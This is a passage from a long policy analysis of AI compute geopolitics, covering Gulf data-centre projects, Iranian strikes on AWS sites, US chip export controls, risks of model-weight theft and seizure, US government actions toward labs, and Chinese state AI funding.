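The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco are also partners. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives a cost of $30 billion, close to Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. That suggests much of its computing time will go to answering queries, though OpenAI could also train models there.

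The campus is not yet doing either on any scale. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December 2026 that Khazna, G42's data centre company, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test their equipment before customers use it. Khazna is also about to hand over a separate 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman (MEED, 2026, *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres*).

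By Bernstein's figures, 200 MW of computing power can run about 65,000 Rubin chips. Each Blackwell chip needs less power, so the 35,000 covered by G42's November licence would use at most half of the two buildings' power. The remaining chips could be ones bought by OpenAI or Oracle, or by G42 under the July exemption.

Humain's plans are larger and less advanced. The company has said it wants 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, including a site of about 500 MW with xAI. The chips covered by its one published allowance would use about 0.1 GW.

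The table converts these sizes into shares of world AI capacity using the two estimates cited earlier, 44 GW from McKinsey and 15 GW from Brookfield. The lower share in each range is based on McKinsey's estimate. The middle column shows each project's share when it is added to today's world total. The last column shows its share if the world total, including the Gulf sites, has tripled by the time those sites are finished.

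| Project | Share if finished today | Share if world capacity triples first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi | 0.5–1.3% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 2–6% | 1–2% |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | 10–25% | 4–11% |
| Campus plus Humain's 6 GW | 20–42% | 8–24% |

The last column is the better guide, because the rest of the world will have built much more by the time either project can be finished. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a single 10 GW campus, also unbuilt, from an energy company owned by SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It would be twice the size of everything planned in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf's new AI sites currently provide at most about 1% of world capacity, and people who describe the region as a third AI superpower are counting capacity that has not been built.

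### Could the chips end up working for China?

A Chinese company can use chips that a smuggler has moved to China, or it can rent chips over the internet and leave them where they are.

Smuggling from a large campus would be hard to hide. If 1% of the chips at a 1 GW site disappeared, 36 cabinets would be missing. Each draws as much power as a small factory, so the American operator would notice within minutes. The stolen chips would be valuable, amounting to about 23,000 H100s, but a smuggler would find it easier to buy through a small trading company that doesn't run a data centre. Dubai has many such companies, and BIS acknowledges in the rule that illicit procurement networks could exploit the UAE's "highly connected" logistics. BIS has export control staff in the country to look for these networks.

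Renting is the more serious problem. If Rubin chips filled the first 200 MW, a customer who rented a tenth of it would have the computing power of almost 60,000 H100s. American export law deals mainly with where a chip goes and who receives it, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use as an export. The July rule does not mention remote access. Companies with headquarters in China need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, including through a subsidiary in Dubai, but a subsidiary that only rents computing time does not receive any chips. To identify such a subsidiary, an operator would have to check who its customers are and who owns them.

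G42's history makes it harder to take this on trust. The company used equipment from Huawei, China's main maker of telecoms gear and AI chips, and in January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. By then G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. Removing the hardware was a real sacrifice for G42, and an outsider could check that it had been done. G42's sale of its ByteDance shares is less reassuring, because the shares stayed in Abu Dhabi.

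G42 runs its American chips under security and compliance rules called the Regulated Technology Environment. The company designed the system and the Commerce Department approved it, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. No public evidence shows that chips from a licensed G42 site have reached China or worked for a Chinese customer. But G42 received its first large licence only in November 2025, and no audit has been published. A public list of who rents the capacity, checked by someone other than G42, would be better evidence than assurances about hardware.

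### Could someone steal or seize the models?

To run a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load the model's weights onto chips there. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. A site that only serves customers exposes the weights as much as one that trains models, so a promise not to train models in the Gulf would not remove this risk.

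Labs can encrypt the weights in storage and decrypt them only inside the chip, with the keys held in the United States. They can also limit how fast data can leave the building, so that copying a terabyte would take long enough for someone to notice. These measures work best against remote hackers. People who can enter the building have more options, such as tampering with the hardware or recruiting a technician.

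RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues (2024), identified 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that labs could not yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable states. That was true of American sites too. A Gulf site adds a host government with its own intelligence service, power over local staff and legal authority over the land. The UAE has the relevant skills. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military operatives settled charges that they had hacked for an Emirati company.

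The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. That control lapsed along with the rest of the rule, so it is now mostly up to the labs which models they place in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could keep its newest model in the US for some months and serve an older one from the Gulf, at some commercial cost.

Seizure means the host government takes over the site by force or by law. It would get the chips, but not the model weights if the operator cut the power quickly, because the chips lose the data in their memory without power. In ordinary times, the UAE would gain almost nothing from seizing a site. It would have a gigawatt of computers but no spare parts or software updates from Nvidia, and Washington could freeze its enormous investments in America. It also relies on American troops for its defence.

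That calculation could change if control of AGI came to depend on one large cluster, which is the situation that worries people most. But the UAE now has a simpler way to get chips. Since July 2026 its defence ministry has been able to import them without a licence, in any quantity Nvidia will sell, and a government that wanted its own military AI would use that route first.

### What the war damaged

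In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire systems ruined more equipment.

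The backup system then failed. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. This works as long as accidents hit one zone at a time. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains, and storage, databases and computing failed widely. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

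Six months later, on 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already used backups to move elsewhere. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. It gave no date for full service and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Amazon's Bahrain cloud business, opened in 2019, was still out of action, although no drone had hit the first building directly.

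An AI lab can avoid permanently losing its weights and training data by storing copies in other countries, but it cannot keep a spare $30 billion cluster. With chips in short supply, replacing a destroyed cluster could take a year or more, and any training run on it would have to wait for space elsewhere.

Iran has already threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters confirmed that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

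Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was redesigning it. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with added protection. The other four would probably move to several sites around the country, some underground, and the most sensitive data might be kept inside mountains in the north. Planners are also adding interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the specifics. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how much time they would add.

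Spreading the campus over several sites would make it harder for drones to destroy but less useful for training. Chips training one model exchange data constantly, and distance slows that exchange, so developers prefer to keep them on one site, though they can easily serve customers from several. Dispersal would also make the model weights a little easier to steal, because copies would be kept in more buildings, each needing its own guards and trusted staff.

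### The case for building there

The Gulf's main advantage is that it has electricity available at all, though supporters of the sites there usually start with its low price. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour saves $88 million a year, about 1% of what Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a gigawatt of computers. A discount of three cents would save 3%, and cooling in the desert would use up part of that. A lab that has to wait an extra year for power in America loses far more than the discount would save.

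Permits come quickly in Abu Dhabi, where the same ruling family controls the land and the main investors. The two governments unveiled the campus in May 2025, and the first two buildings were complete about 19 months later, during a war. That is fast for a new site of this size, but companies have built as quickly in Texas. Crusoe started construction at Abilene in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first chips there about a year later.

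Many American communities are less welcoming than Abilene. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The news site Capital B listed Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The measures would restrict construction, but a developer who loses one can often try the next county. In the weeks before AWS gave up on its data in Bahrain, Amazon announced a third campus in Louisiana, which brought its plans for that state to about $18 billion for the year. Local resistance has so far made American sites slower and more expensive to find. Resistance would strengthen the argument for the Gulf much more if whole states began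 to refuse data centres.

The diplomatic argument is that Gulf states would buy Chinese chips if the United States refused to sell them American ones. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the November approvals as central to a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy". The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology, so Washington has already gained a concrete concession. But if China could not have supplied enough chips for a 5 GW campus, the UAE gave up less than it appeared to, and the United States could have asked for stricter terms.

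The argument also applies only to data centres that serve customers. Moving an American lab's largest training run to the Gulf would do nothing more to keep other countries on American technology.

### The case against

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known warning in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI to be trained and run on the clusters that companies were then planning, so he argued that they should be built in the United States or close democratic allies. He wrote that a Middle Eastern autocracy hosting them could steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China, or seize the data centre once the race became intense. Even an unspoken threat to do so would give the host power over American decisions. He compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s.

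Aschenbrenner also rejected the claim that America had no room. He thought it had plenty of natural gas, and that the obstacles were permitting and climate commitments, which politicians could change. If Kalra and colleagues are right that electricity will influence where AGI ends up, each gigawatt that America fails to supply at home makes the Gulf's offer harder to refuse.

Two and a half years later, there is no public record of a seizure or of model weights being stolen from a Gulf site, but the sites are too new for this to be much evidence that they are safe. The danger that has materialised is attack by a third country, and the war has changed the opinion of people otherwise friendly to the region. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe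 havens, and that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary". Amodei's objection to putting large clusters under authoritarian governments does not depend on the war.

A host country's power over a lab depends on how much of the lab's computing sits in its territory, and the formula for turning compute into months gives a rough estimate of that power. Suppose a lab has 10 GW in America and 1 GW in Abu Dhabi. If the host switched off the gigawatt, the lab would fall back by about a month at the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, which is hardly enough to make an American company obey a foreign government. If the lab had 5 GW in Abu Dhabi instead of 1, it would lose four to five months, or more if chips were too scarce to replace the lost capacity. That threat could change the lab's decisions, particularly if its rivals were only a few months behind. The first 200 MW is far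 too small to give the host this much power, but the full campus could do so if one lab took most of the space or if American sites fell well behind schedule.

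## Weighing what the US government does

Washington has some control over whether American data centres are built on schedule, and the Gulf's sites become more important if they fall behind. It also decides which chips Chinese labs can buy and, increasingly, what American labs may do with their own models. The chip controls probably matter most to the race. They may add many months to the American lead over Chinese labs, whereas federal help for American firms has been small compared with private spending.

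### How the chip limits work

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules give each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at half the bit length gets the same score.

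Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. They also need one for some slower chips that have high performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise get round the limit by linking many small, dense chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to Chinese companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
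| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | Refusal is the default |
| Rubin | 140,000 | Refusal is the default |

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits. The 2022 rule also depended on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold China a version of the H100 with slower connections. When officials closed that gap in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which scores just under 2,400, the level at which a lighter set of restrictions began. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's score, but the score doesn't measure memory speed. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at answering users' queries, a quality Chinese companies wanted.

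### Approving a sale does not deliver a chip

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration reversed itself, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

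The next reversal came in late 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a chip that scores 6.7 times as high as the H20. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. The US government eventually cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

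China received far less computing power than the US approved for export. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said that shipments had stopped.

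If each of the ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips, the total would be 100,000, which at a plausible price of $24,000 each would account for the whole $2.4 billion. By this rough estimate, about six chips were waiting in Hong Kong for every one that reached a Chinese company. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have as much computing power as about a quarter of a gigawatt of Rubin chips, and they would be valuable to a Chinese lab if Beijing released them.

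Announcements of new restrictions call for the same care. A change in the rules affects the race only after an exporter gets or loses a licence, a shipment moves or stops, and a lab has more or fewer chips running. The H200 policy reached the shipment stage, then largely stalled at Chinese customs.

The loss hardly hurt Nvidia. The $2.4 billion was about two days of its data centre sales, which Nvidia reported had risen 110% in a year.

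### Renting and smuggling

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad that they could not legally buy. Some may have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these subsidiaries need licences too, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that unclear rules may have left a gap for 18 months. Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

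A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly addresses renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by an American law firm, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, although some news reports described it as a restriction on data centres in those countries.

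The limit is low:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s

A little more than one rack of Rubin chips would exceed the rule's threshold. Renting a tenth of Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW would provide the computing power of almost 60,000 H100s, nearly 80 times the threshold. The rule therefore addresses the problem of rentals at Gulf sites, which the UAE's July exemption had left open. Operators must add up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts from many unconnected operators, but that would suit answering queries much better than training a large model.

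Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying users with American headquarters. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these five countries.

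How much the rule matters will depend on enforcement. An exporter has to know, or have reason to know, who the real customer is, and a shell company can hide that. There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own rule. The agency that had hurried the H200 approvals will now handle the licences.

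Smuggling is harder to measure, because firm numbers exist only for smugglers who were caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 is more than the roughly 100,000 H200s that Chinese companies appear to have received legally in 2026.

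The largest current case involves Megaspeed, which operates data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The deals are worth five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter, so diverting even a modest share would matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records to learn whether officials mishandled the investigation.

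### How many months the controls are worth

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that Biddle criticised, makes a strong case for the controls. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. Anthropic argues that tighter controls, together with action to stop Chinese labs from copying American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with those labs, so it would benefit commercially from the policy.

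The formula for turning compute into months gives a similar answer. At the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, it takes 24 to 31 months for compute to grow 11-fold. But the controls deserve credit for only part of that lead, because American companies have more money and would have bought more chips than Chinese companies anyway. Suppose that the ratio would have been four to one without controls. The controls would then account for 10 to 13 months:

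log₂(11 ÷ 4) × 7 to 9 months = 10 to 13 months

The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration. The controls would be worth far more if Chinese companies could have matched American purchases, and less if Beijing would have kept American chips out regardless. Still, the controls look more important than Gulf money, which came to about three months even in the extreme case where all of it paid for additional data centres.

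A lead in compute also overstates the lead in models. Anthropic puts the current lead in models at "at least several months", and blames its narrowing on rented chips, smuggling and distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, the controls have achieved much less than the formula suggests, and closing these loopholes would help more than further limits on chip speeds.

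Opponents of the controls, most prominently Jensen Huang when he ran Nvidia, argue that the controls push China to develop its own chips, and that selling American ones would keep Chinese companies dependent. The H200 episode is evidence against the second claim, because Washington offered the chips and Beijing chose not to depend on them. It is harder to judge whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls, as Anthropic points out, but Chinese chip companies did gain customers who could no longer count on Nvidia.

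Controls on chipmaking tools could have a longer-lasting effect. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed it to ship one to China. In 2022 the United States restricted many other tools, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. China can still buy and service some older lithography machines, and Anthropic wants governments to stop both.

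A president can reverse a ban on chip sales in a day, as happened with the H20, and the buyer can have the chips running within months. A factory takes years to build and longer to run well. Controls on chipmaking tools are therefore less exposed to political reversals, although they do nothing about the chips that China buys, rents or smuggles now. Their effect is already visible in Anthropic's forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

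### Helping American firms build

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, listed more than 90 measures to speed up AI development, build infrastructure and export American technology. On the same day, President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and had said it hoped to have data centres operating on its land by the end of 2027.

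The benefit of a faster permit depends on how much capacity it brings forward. If a lab with 10 GW gets another gigawatt a year early, it is about a month ahead for that year. But federal permits are often not what delays a data centre. Most data centres stand on private land, where state and local governments decide whether to approve them, and voters have recently opposed many of these projects. OpenAI was already using its first chips at Abilene before the July order.

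Power plants and long-distance transmission lines are a better target, because federal agencies have more say over them. Anthropic wants the federal government to speed up permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear projects, and for the lines that carry their electricity to data centres. Power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres, so even successful reforms would have added little computing power by late 2026.

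Export promotion has a different goal, which is to spread American AI more widely. A federal programme created in 2025 helps American companies sell chips, data centres, models and applications abroad as a package. While chips are scarce, these sales may leave fewer for American labs.

Federal contracts are small by the labs' standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.3% of the $237 billion that three of those labs raised in their four big rounds of 2026. The contracts may have been more useful for winning other government customers than for the money itself. The Energy Department also plans a supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. That is large for public research, but it would have about a ninth of the computing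 power of a gigawatt site full of Rubin chips.

The government has also become a shareholder in the chip industry. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chipmaker, in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants and contracts that it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. The stake did not come with a board seat. In December the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing light sources for chipmaking machines.

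Neither investment will bring AGI closer soon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips, and Intel is years from being able to make them at the same scale. The Intel stake is better understood as insurance against losing access to Taiwan. That insurance could be decisive in a war, but it hardly affects who is ahead in 2027.

Some federal policies slow the labs down. The AI industry relies heavily on foreign researchers, and in September 2025 the administration introduced a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. Large labs can afford the fee more easily than the startups and universities that train their future staff.

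### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Federal orders to a single lab have disrupted more than any subsidy has helped. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for unlawful surveillance, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

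On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law.

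Losing a $200 million contract could not seriously slow Anthropic, which had raised $30 billion that month. Hegseth had also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the formal designation was much narrower. Amazon and Google are military contractors and supply much of Anthropic's compute, so the broader ban could have shut down most of its research within weeks if the government had been able to enforce it.

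The dispute did not deter investors. Anthropic's May round was more than twice the size of February's, and MGX and QIA invested in both. The two funds kept backing a lab the president had blacklisted, even though their governments depend on Washington for chips and defence. Either the funds expected the dispute to pass, or nobody in Washington asked them to stay away.

It may have had more effect on the other labs, which saw that refusing the Pentagon could endanger their business. They could respond by accepting military uses they would otherwise have refused, or by avoiding government work.

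### Controls on models, and the Super Intelligence Force

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a directive that required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The directive was reportedly a response to the models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

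The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States. If they included Anthropic employees, the directive could have slowed research as well as sales, because labs use their best models to write code and run experiments. The lasting financial damage looks small, since investors valued the company at $1.6 trillion five months later.

The government can evidently take a frontier model off the market within days, even without a law written for that purpose. In November it formally withdrew the Biden administration's unenforced export control on model weights. Labs are therefore less likely to face a standing rule and more likely to face a sudden order, which is hard to plan for.

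The Super Intelligence Force has so far proved less powerful than its name suggests. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) lists four leaders and notes that Trump did not specify its powers or any oversight.

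Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Consultation alone will not change how fast a lab works, but the task force could speed labs up by settling disputes between agencies or slow them down by reviewing models before release. Evidence of either would be an order naming the task force, a budget for it, or a release that a lab postponed at its request.

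### Safety bills before Congress

Congress has considered making safety testing compulsory. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

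Anthropic has proposed lighter obligations. Developers would test for catastrophic risks, use independent evaluators, and disclose their risk assessments and safety incidents. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026) that the company had been circulating draft legislation in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

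A testing requirement would delay releases for as long as the tests took. If an American lab had to wait 60 days and Chinese labs did not, the lead in publicly available models would shrink by about two months. The lead in research would shrink less, because the lab could use the new model internally while it waited. A rule that required approval before training began would set the lab back more, because expensive chips might sit idle or do less useful work. Testing could also save time if it prevented an accident that led Washington to shut a model down as abruptly as it did in June.

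None of these effects has happened yet. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

### The argument over a government AGI project

The government could intervene much more heavily by leading the development of AGI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made this its top recommendation, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The government would give AI, cloud and data centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a stricter definition than most labs use.

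Aschenbrenner, who expected such a project by 2027 or 2028, argued that it was needed because a startup cannot protect model weights from foreign intelligence services, and because a technology with such military importance needs a proper chain of command. Supporters also say a single project could pool the chips now divided among competing labs, and might be safer because labs that no longer had to beat one another could spend longer on testing.

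Critics doubt that the project would reduce the pressure to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it, and that a site that large would be impossible to hide. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) adds the domestic objection that whoever controlled the only project could gain enormous power, with no rival lab to check them. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had offered little evidence that Beijing was running an equivalent programme.

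The case for the government pooling labs' chips is stronger than the case for it spending more money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a project matching the Apollo programme's peak share of national income, about 0.8%, would cost about $244 billion a year. The five largest cloud companies are spending more than three times that in 2026, so a government spending on that scale would now mostly compete with them for the same chips. Combining several labs' existing chips could still make a much larger training run possible, though the reorganisation might delay work by months and many researchers might refuse to work for the government.

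The closest thing to a US government AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. In his order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission connects the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research and leaves AGI to private companies. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would set out options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

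The US government has had little reason to go further while others were willing to pay. A federal project would need Congress to approve hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Gulf pledges required no vote. In return, the Gulf states wanted access to chips and the prospect of faster investment reviews. Officials have also found that they can direct a private lab without owning it.

The administration has also refused to insure the labs against failure. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for its data centres, then withdrew the remark after criticism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and that if one lab failed, others would take its place. A lab in trouble would therefore have to raise private money, and in a market downturn the Gulf funds might be among the few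 investors able to supply it. The administration would then have to choose between accepting greater Gulf ownership, letting the lab fail and bailing it out after all.

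## Weighing what the Chinese government does

The Chinese government provides a far larger share of its AI industry's funding than the US government does, but Chinese labs are shorter of chips than of money. Beijing has spent years trying to make advanced chips at home. It has also kept out American chips that Chinese labs could have used.

### Where the state's money goes

The largest source is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its three phases were about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. They total 687 billion yuan, or about $102 billion at 2026 exchange rates. These figures are commitments, as is MGX's $49 billion.

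China also has a newer, smaller fund for AI companies. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports that the 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) national AI fund has made its first investments. The official who announced this did not name the companies or the amounts, but one deal is public. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund joined a $209 million investment in Kling, which makes a video generator. The whole fund is less than a fifth the size of MGX's. Chinese corporate records list the Big Fund's third phase as the AI fund's main investor, so adding the two funds together counts most of the $9 billion twice.

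Cities and provinces also run hundreds of funds, usually to build up local industry. *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (姚, 2026) describes a 1 billion yuan AI fund in the industrial city of Shenyang, which will back robots and AI for manufacturing. A fund in Hunan province with the same target size will invest in smart weighing equipment. Some local money reaches developers of large models. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) puts Hangzhou's investment in 01.AI at hundreds of millions of yuan, or at most about $150 million. A large local fund is not necessarily meant for AI. The largest announced in 2026, as of late June, was a 22 billion yuan fund in Beijing, but its purpose is to reform state-owned companies, according to 投中网's *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京* (2026).

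State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data firm Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, explains that this money passes through national funds, local funds, state companies and privately managed funds. An analyst can therefore count the same yuan at several levels. A local official may also care more about getting a factory built nearby than about which lab trains the best model, so a high state share does not mean Beijing is directing the labs' research.

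### How much Chinese and American labs raise

Chinese AI companies raised over 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half*. That is about 11% of the $416.6 billion that AI companies raised in those months, if both counts define an AI company in the same way. ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026) reports a much larger gap, citing an estimate by the research firm BMI that private AI investment in the United States is around 23 times mainland China's. Counting only private money makes China's investment look unusually small, because so much of it comes from the state.

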